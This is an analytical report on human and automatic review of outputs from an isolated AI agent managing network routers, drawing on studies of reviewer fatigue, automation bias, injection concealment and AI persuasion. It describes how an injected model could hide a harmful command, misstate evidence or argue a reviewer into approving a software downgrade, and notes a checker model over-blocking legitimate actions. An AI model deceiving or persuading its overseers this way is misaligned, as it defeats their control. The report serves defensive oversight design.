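| Where the catch rate comes from | Rate | Stopped, of 5 | Approved in a year, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
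| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.3 | 69 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 0.7 | 63 |
| Game players, rarest items | 27% | 1.4 | 53 |
| Yan's participants who decided on every action | 59.6% | 3.0 | 29 |
| Radiologists in ordinary screening | 70% | 3.5 | 22 |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of injected outputs, the team stops fewer than one of the five. It spends 500 hours on review in those 25 days, or about 735 hours for each injected output it stops. Even reviewers as good as the radiologists would approve 22 injected outputs a year. The limits on what an approved change can do, such as the trial on a single router, therefore have to be designed on the assumption that some approvals are wrong.

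### Spending attention where it counts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard that sends more and more agent actions to a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* items, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further item, down to a floor of 20%. With *C* at 25 and 125 actions in total, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the simulation shows only that more review can be less safe if people tire in roughly this way.

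On the same curve, one reviewer who read all 400 outputs would catch about 29% of the bad ones on average, while one who read only 40 would catch 94% of the bad ones among those 40. The router team would do better to have one reviewer read 40 as long as those 40 include more than about 31% of all the bad outputs. The expensive alternative is to have the ten reviewers from the staffing calculation read 40 each.

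The team can choose the 40 outputs for human review according to their possible consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some outright. Suppose that 360 of the day's outputs are sorting answers and router counts, and the other 40 are recommendations and pages of free text. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 40 would take 10 hours, half the original total. If all the injected outputs are among the 40, they will still be rare, but they will make up one in 200 of the outputs that people read instead of one in 2,000.

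A program has to do this sorting by the type of output and the action it proposes, not by the urgency stated in the record, because an injected model could write anything there. Attackers may target the outputs nobody reads, so the 360 unread ones must be harmless enough even when they are false. An engineer can reread a small random sample of the bulletins the agent dismissed, to find flaws hidden by a false sorting answer.

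The team could also ask the engineer to make fewer, larger decisions. When eleven routers need the same change, the engineer could review it once, with the reasons and expected effects, instead of eleven times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this kind of batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer sees all the changes together. Anthropic's figures on rejected plans are mildly encouraging for this approach. Each batch should have a single purpose, though. A reviewer who sees thirty unrelated changes on one screen is tempted to skim, and a harmful line then gets less attention than it would have had alone.

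No research establishes how long a release reviewer can work before needing a break. Half an hour is a reasonable starting limit, which the team can adjust after measuring how its own reviewers perform. Capping the number of outputs each person reviews is probably better than forcing a delay before the "approve" button works, because slowing people down did not help in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

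If reviews are capped, the queue will overflow on some days. When a team has capacity for 40 careful reviews and 70 outputs arrive, reviewers will be tempted to speed up, which is the worst outcome because it makes every approval that day less reliable. It is safer to let outputs that nobody has reviewed by a deadline lapse and stay in the enclave, although this may also hold back outputs that should be released. An automatic checker that blocks by default can have the same problem. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the model behind Claude Code's checker with a stronger one. The number of forbidden actions it let through fell from 10 of 24 to one, but wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The new model had declined to give a verdict in all 197 cases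 that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code counts a missing verdict as a block.

Rejecting by default also lets an attacker suppress honest warnings by filling the queue. The team can limit this with a quota for each outside source, so that a flood of documents from one source displaces only the outputs based on it. Engineers also need a way to ask for a particular output before it lapses, in case a maker announces a serious flaw on a busy day.

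### The case for automatic review, and Willison's objection

The router team still has to decide whether a classifier should approve the 360 routine outputs, or even all 400. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use explanations to persuade it. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

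That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block one or two of the team's outputs a day. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Auto mode is the default in recent versions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

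Independent results are much worse than Anthropic's. Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on 128 routine operations tasks, such as cleaning up old files, and recorded how often each product's own checker approved actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Unlike in Anthropic's test, the forbidden actions were not obviously dangerous. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete the user's files but not a colleague's. In 132 of 143 cases, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule.

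When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. This is encouraging for the router team, because a record with four fixed fields makes it easy to state which routers, which services and which actions need no further approval. The result also suggests that an automatic reviewer with vague instructions would perform little better than a tired person.

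Simon Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, responded to Anthropic's experiment the day after it appeared. He accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through and wants more independent confirmation. An action can also look routine while the harm lies in something the classifier never examines. He therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage if triggered in the wrong way.

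The 11% miss rate matters more against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half of the time in six attempts and about 90% of the time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, and blocked ones might alert the team, but a miss rate that is tolerable for an agent's mistakes can be far too high for repeated attacks. In the running example, an 11% miss rate would let through eight of the 73 injected outputs in a year.

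The enclave already applies Willison's preference to the agent itself. The same preference is a reason to limit the return channel to narrow output types rather than count on any reviewer, human or automatic, to recognise every bad output. Anthropic does not dispute this for serious cases. It describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", which surely includes a controller for a military network.

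The team can reasonably let a classifier with explicit rules approve the 360 routine outputs. The classifier could also hold, but not release, any of the 40 outputs that people review. Those reviewers need to check information the classifier lacks, such as the maker's notice and the live inventory. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point. An engineer who reads the same record as the classifier, but faster and less patiently, would add about as little.

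## When reviewers trust the machine's verdict too much

The testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands had to judge each command for themselves. A release reviewer usually has help, because the guard has already checked the output and another AI model may have scored it. That help can make the reviewer less careful. Automation bias means relying on a machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two errors that this bias causes. They are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

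Reviewers can reasonably use a machine's verdict, but they trust it too much when they rely on it for something the machine did not check, or stop examining the output because the verdict is usually right.

### Where the two errors enter release review

Reviewers in the router team might see three kinds of verdict, and each can lead to both errors:

| What the reviewer sees | Error of omission | Error of commission |
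|---|---|---|
| The guard's "clean" mark or alarm | Releasing a paraphrased secret because the guard flagged no words | Rejecting an honest report because the guard flagged a product called Sentinel |
| An AI pre-reviewer's risk score | Not looking for a harmful change because the score came with no warnings | Approving a change that the maker's notice advises against, because the score was good |
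| A passed dry run | Overlooking a program that connects once a month, because the past week's traffic showed no problem | Adding an exception for blocked traffic that in fact came from an intruder |

Reviewers can easily overtrust the clean mark because it is nearly always right. With five leaks in 10,000 outputs, even a guard that passed everything unread would be right about secrecy 99.95% of the time. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from daily experience about how well the guard works. High accuracy also seems to make people rely on an aid more. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

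The team lets its AI pre-reviewer, a classifier, hold any of the 40 outputs that people review, but not release them. If reviewers can see the classifier's score and sign whatever scores well, the classifier is in effect deciding what gets released, even though a person signs each output.

### Silent defects behind passed tests

The most detailed recent evidence on passed tests comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each person had six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the automatic checks for another, and code with a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal, for the third. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

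Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they succeeded. Participants saw how their solutions had done after the first round. They resolved 28% of silent defects in that round and 51% in the second, but their average confidence hardly changed. The router team should therefore not use a reviewer's stated confidence to decide which approvals need another review.

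In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the required test, but often in a way that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

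When participants examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, they resolved 26 of 40 defects. In the other 31 cases, they resolved two. The difference is large, but nobody assigned participants to one kind of check or the other, and better programmers probably knew what to test. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, and advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

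Detection also seemed to depend on what the agent had just done. When silent defects came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The natural explanation is that a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

The samples are too small to establish this. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the 24 from 12. Even if every case were independent, the 95% ranges would overlap, at roughly 0.2% to 41% for the first group and 29% to 71% for the second. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. They call the result suggestive. The result gives no usable estimate of how long extra vigilance lasts. But about a thousand outputs pass on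 the router team's return channel for every bad one, so vigilance could lapse much more slowly than in the study and the lapse would still matter.

### Supervising agents that use websites

In February 2026, a group mostly at Microsoft Research published a test of whether a clearer display would help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company, who judged the work of an agent that operates a web browser.

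The first study used an ordinary log of the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

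For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence in the log. Each participant judged some answers with the new interface and some with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new interface and 73% (35 of 48) with the ordinary log. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

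Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants who approved a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 wrong approvals with each interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got one. The agent's mistakes in this study were unintentional, but an injected model could write its account to deceive. A release screen should therefore never turn the agent's statements into check marks.

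Supervision looked more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, for which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and, for another eight, watched a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement.

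Supervising participants avoided ten of the designs more often than participants working alone, and two less often. Everyone in both conditions avoided the other four. Boxes ticked in advance were avoided by 80% of supervising participants and 33% of those working alone, and misleadingly worded questions by 82% and 45%. Only 33% of supervising participants and 20% of those working alone avoided hiding information in places where people seldom look. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer.

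Much of the improvement came from participants cautiously stopping a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they had not recognised the manipulation. The agent's requests for confirmation may also have helped. In an earlier test, Operator had paused to ask for confirmation on both designs with the large gains, and participants almost always looked closely when it asked.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. In 66% of their answers, supervising participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives. An engineer could likewise check a proposed firewall rule carefully but never ask whether the maker's bulletin describes a worse flaw in other routers. To notice that omission, the engineer has to read the whole bulletin, not just the sentence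 that supports the rule.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, led the Army's later effort to improve operators' vigilance. A general described the operators' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley blames the shootdowns on poor preparation of the crews and a naive trust in the automatic mode that had grown after the 1991 Gulf War.

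The Tornado is the clearer case of automation bias. The system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired on it in self-defence. According to Hawley, they did what their training and commanders had taught them.

Commanders then tried to add a second check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the units were still in automatic mode and one fired at once. There was no incoming missile to hit, and the interceptor locked on to the F-18. The cause was at least partly confusion about what the order would do, not just too much trust in the system. Similarly, a human step in a release procedure protects only if the person taking it knows what it sets off.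 An engineer who thinks "approve" means "send to the next check" should not have a button that changes the firewall.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the Army could not have prevented the malfunction by improving its organisational culture, because it resulted from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during Patriot's development. This explanation is compatible with one that emphasises the crews, since a classification error kills people only if the crew also fails to catch it. Ding's argument means that training reviewers is no substitute for reporting the guard's mistakes to its makers and getting them fixed.

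People can also trust a machine's verdict too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call this tendency to reject sound machine advice "algorithm aversion". The router team's reviewers have a strong reason to develop it, because more than 99% of the guard's leak alarms are false.

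### Experiments with aircraft identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A random draw determined whether the advice was right.

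Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to switch after AI advice. In the statistical model, they switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These are not error rates, because switching can also correct a mistake. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

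In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

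Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so it does not mean that nearly half the participants distrusted the advice.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public did, and did better on the practice pictures (77% correct, compared with 52%). The experiment also tested only errors of commission. A release reviewer's harder problem is likely to be catching injected output that comes with no machine verdict.

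Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had gone through extensive testing. In this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, though trusting a tested system more is sensible in general. A team that labels a tool a "certified guard" could similarly raise an engineer's trust in a firewall change, even though the certification does not cover the change.

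### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding a second person is the usual response to an unreliable check. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested this remedy in the late 1990s with simulated flying tasks. They had already found that students with a very reliable but imperfect monitoring aid did worse than students with no aid. In a study published in 2000, they compared students working alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the aid did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. A 2001 study found that automation bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

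These experiments are old and concern cockpits rather than documents, but the reason for the result probably applies to document review too. A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first misses, and seeing the same verdict first tends to make both miss the same things. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking.

Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of injected outputs, like the radiologists in ordinary screening, and so approves 22 of the 73 in a year. If a second reviewer had the same miss rate but made errors independently, only 9% would be missed by both, and about seven would get through.

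Now suppose that for a share *q* of injected outputs, a favourable machine verdict leads every reviewer who sees it to approve, and that each reviewer independently misses a share *r* of the rest. The share that both miss is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*².

With *q* at 20% and *r* at 12.5%, one reviewer still misses 30%, but two reviewers together miss about 21%. About 16 injected outputs a year would get through, and review would take the team twice as long. Adding more reviewers could never bring the miss rate below 20% as long as they all saw the same verdict. The values are invented, but any shared cause of error sets a minimum miss rate in this way.

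The team's approval for disclosure can influence its later approval for action, even though the two are not double review in this sense. An engineer who receives a signed record may take the signature to mean that somebody has already judged the change safe, so the screen should show that the signature covers only disclosure.

Changes that cannot be undone need two people to answer the same question. The team should hide the first reviewer's decision and any machine score from the second reviewer. It also helps if the two start from different sources, such as the maker's notice for one and the live network for the other.

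### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Asking for a specific check** has the most promising evidence, though nobody has tested it on a return channel. In the coding experiment, targeted checks were associated with far more resolved defects than generic ones. The router team's approval form could ask which fix the maker's notice recommends and how many affected routers are in the live inventory. A program can check the second answer against the inventory. A box labelled "I have checked the notice" would be much weaker, because an engineer can tick it without opening the notice.

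A fixed question covers only the risks its author thought of. In five of the 40 targeted cases in the coding experiment, participants examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. The engineer should therefore also have to state on the form one way this particular change could do harm, and what they did to rule it out.

**Recording one's own judgement first** has some experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people with several designs meant to make them think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision before showing the AI's. Taken together, people relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with explanations alone, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. In the aircraft experiments everyone answered before seeing the advice, so those experiments can't show how much answering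 first helps. Even the cadets sometimes gave up their own answer for a wrong one, so it doesn't fully prevent the problem.

The router team can strengthen this remedy by making it harder to switch from "hold" to "approve" than the reverse. Engineers who first decided to approve an output may switch to "hold" as soon as the classifier flags a concern. Those who first decided to hold it should need new evidence from outside the enclave before switching to "approve", and a good classifier score should not count as evidence. The classifier can then only make the review more cautious, so some harmless outputs will wait longer.

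**Hiding the clean mark** from the engineer makes sense because the mark concerns only secrecy, though no study covered here tested this directly. Hiding it from the disclosure reviewer would achieve less, because a reviewer who sees some outputs marked as held will assume the rest are clean. The guard could instead withhold all its findings until the reviewer has recorded a first decision.

Changing the mark from "clean" to something like "no listed words found; advice not checked" is easy and makes it more accurate, but it probably won't help much on its own. The participants in the coding experiment had read that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and they still missed most of the silent defects.

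**Training** has a mixed record. In the 2000 crew study, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and with professional pilots neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify had an effect. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomes the change but thinks the training is still too short for such a complex job, and he doesn't measure whether it worked. The rise from 28% to 51% in the coding experiment may mean people learn from seeing their own misses, although practice could also explain it. The router team would do better to show reviewers outputs they wrongly approved than to give another general lecture on AI.

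**Accountability** can help, depending on what reviewers must answer for. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same benefit. A team that questions its reviewers about the length of the queue can therefore expect them to approve outputs faster, but not more accurately.

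Blaming a reviewer after an accident is a poor substitute for equipping them to prevent it. When Patriot shot down the F-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A release reviewer can reasonably answer for an approval only if the team has given them time to check it, access to sources outside the enclave, and the authority to refuse.

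## When an injected model misleads or persuades its reviewer

In the automation bias experiments, machines gave bad advice by accident or by random draw. An injected model can give bad advice on purpose, and the attacker can shape both the harmful proposal and the explanation the reviewer reads. That explanation can lack the signs an honest agent often leaves when it misreads a bulletin, such as a reason that doesn't fit the recommended action.

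Bayes' rule shows how this weakens the reviewer's evidence. If *E* is the agent's explanation, then

(odds of injection after reading *E*) = (odds before) × *P*(*E* | injected) / *P*(*E* | honest).

In the running example, the odds of injection before reading are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. If an injected model writes exactly what an honest one would have written, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same, however carefully the reviewer reads. A fact from outside the enclave can change the odds. Suppose the router maker's notice contradicts 90% of injected recommendations and 1% of honest ones. A contradiction then multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 22. An honest mistake is still more likely than injection, but the engineer doesn't have to decide which it is, because a recommendation that contradicts the notice should be stopped in either case.

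### Hiding, misstating and arguing

Suppose that the team's eleven routers run version 4.3 of the maker's software, which repaired a serious flaw in version 4.2. An attacker who wants them back on version 4.2 could use an injected agent in three ways:

| Method | What the engineer reads | What is wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the act | A summary of routine changes to settings, above a list of 300 lines | One line reinstalls version 4.2 | The full command, as the router will interpret it |
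| Misstating the evidence | A recommendation to leave version 4.3 because it has a flaw | The flaw is in version 4.2 | The maker's notice |
| Arguing for approval | A page of true statements about crashes under version 4.3 and the cost of delay | The page gives the old flaw far too little weight | An engineer who judges the change without reading the page |

Reviewers can catch a hidden act by reading the whole command and a false statement by looking up the fact, but a good argument can pass both checks. The reviewer may know exactly what the change does, confirm every sentence and still approve something harmful, because the attacker chose which true sentences to include.

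### Concealment in a public competition

The best measurements of concealment come from a competition that Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user. In one task, participants had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages.

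Two automatic judges scored the attempts. The tool judge was a program that compared the agent's actions with the harmful action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment of both the injection and the harmful action. Every score had to be above 7. Most tasks used both judges, but two used only the prompt judge and seven used only the tool judge, so success in those seven did not require concealment.

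Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, but 24% to 46% of those responses also passed the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those responses passed the concealment test.

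A model that resists injection well may still give no sign when an injection succeeds. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but after a harmful action it passed the concealment test more often (38% compared with 33%). A team choosing a model for its enclave should therefore ask for both the hijacking rate and the concealment rate. If the range of concealment rates for the more robust models applied to the running example's 73 injected outputs a year, 18 to 34 of them would show no sign of the attack.

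That estimate is rough because no person tried to spot the concealed attacks. The prompt judge also had a description of the scenario, which a release reviewer would not have, so reviewers might miss more attacks than it did. However, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggests that tests in which one AI model persuades another may overestimate how easily people give in, at least in one scenario about asking for money.

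The overall success rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve against the same models. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for extra safety filters to be off. Developers have since released newer models.

Agents that concealed a harmful action in their final message still left it in the record of what they had done. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can usefully inspect such long records, but a program can search them for particular events. In the enclave, an injected agent might alter the local copy of the equipment inventory and then return an ordinary output. The disclosure reviewer would see nothing wrong, but a program searching the record could flag the change to the inventory.

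### How well AI models persuade people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each model had instructions to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

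Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The more persuasive versions were less accurate. The most persuasive ones made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. An average version made about six, and 16% were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. A reviewer who checks a persuasive page will therefore often find something false in it, but an injected model could also argue well without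 making false statements.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders using 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Its advantage was somewhat smaller with participants who knew more about the issue.

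In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with an AI assistant, such as whom to hire or whether to give a coding agent access to their files. These decisions are closer to approving an action than a small change of opinion is. When the assistant had a hidden goal, people made the decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time. Some of them might have made the same decisions without any persuasion, so the model's influence was probably smaller than this figure suggests.

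People do not always learn to distrust an adviser that repeatedly misleads them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI. People who saw the correct answer after each discussion soon learned whom to trust, and followed a consistently wrong adviser 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser still persuaded people 48% of the time. A release reviewer usually works without such feedback, since a harmful change may show no effect for months.

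### False verdicts with good explanations

An output on the return channel is usually a recommendation with reasons, not a conversation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested a similar format in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating.

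A false verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In a comparison not planned in advance, people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less effective at raising belief in false headlines. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at resisting deception, and were slightly more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation.

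The explanations were short and came from GPT-3, as Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) note in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the paper. Newer models write far better, though the researchers removed the poorest explanations before the test.

Knowing a subject may protect a reviewer better than feeling knowledgeable about it. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in an AI's answers to exam questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each answer came with an explanation. When people relied on the explanation, their average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. But they relied on their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers, and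 on the explanation for almost two thirds. The most trusted false explanations resembled ordinary expert writing, so a reviewer should not trust an explanation because its tone is sober.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested trained release reviewers, and no published study appears to have tested such reviewers on outputs that an injected model wrote to persuade them. The participants were mostly students and members of the public. Even *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people, recruited them through crowd-working platforms and asked about public policy, finance and health.

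The opinion studies are especially hard to apply. A political question often has no correct answer to look up, while the engineer can find out which software version has the flaw. The engineer also has expert knowledge, responsibility for the network and the authority to refuse. All this should make persuasion harder. But participants in these studies had no queue of outputs to get through and had not just seen hundreds of honest recommendations from the same agent. A 10-point change in opinion therefore does not imply a 10% chance of a wrong approval, and training does not necessarily remove the danger.

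The evidence about professionals is only suggestive. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, in which misleading explanations of an older kind of AI model could deceive experts. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from an agent, and 56% said they inspected the actual changes. The survey did not measure how many faults they missed. In the trial where human reviewers removed all 13 planted instructions from an agent's memory, the instructions were short rules that looked plainly wrong and came with no argument for keeping them.

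Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, agree that researchers have recognised this threat but not studied it systematically. They cite an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people on an open-source project to accept malicious code. Persuading a technical reviewer is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but nobody knows how often it would work on the return channel.

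### A misleading summary with one false statement

In the running example, suppose the injected agent returns a short page recommending that the team reinstall version 4.2 on the eleven routers. The engineer checks each statement against a source outside the enclave:

| Statement in the summary | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven of the team's routers run version 4.3 | Live inventory | True |
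| The maker still offers version 4.2 | Maker's download page | True |
| Reinstalling takes four minutes and keeps all settings | Maker's manual | True |
| Traffic flows normally under version 4.2 | Test on a spare router | True |
| Version 4.3 has a serious flaw that version 4.2 does not | Maker's security notice | False, because the flaw is in 4.2 and 4.3 repairs it |

Only the maker's list of affected versions exposes the attack here. The program that holds dangerous changes would find that no base loses its connection. A trial on one router would also go well, because a router with a security flaw works normally until someone exploits it.

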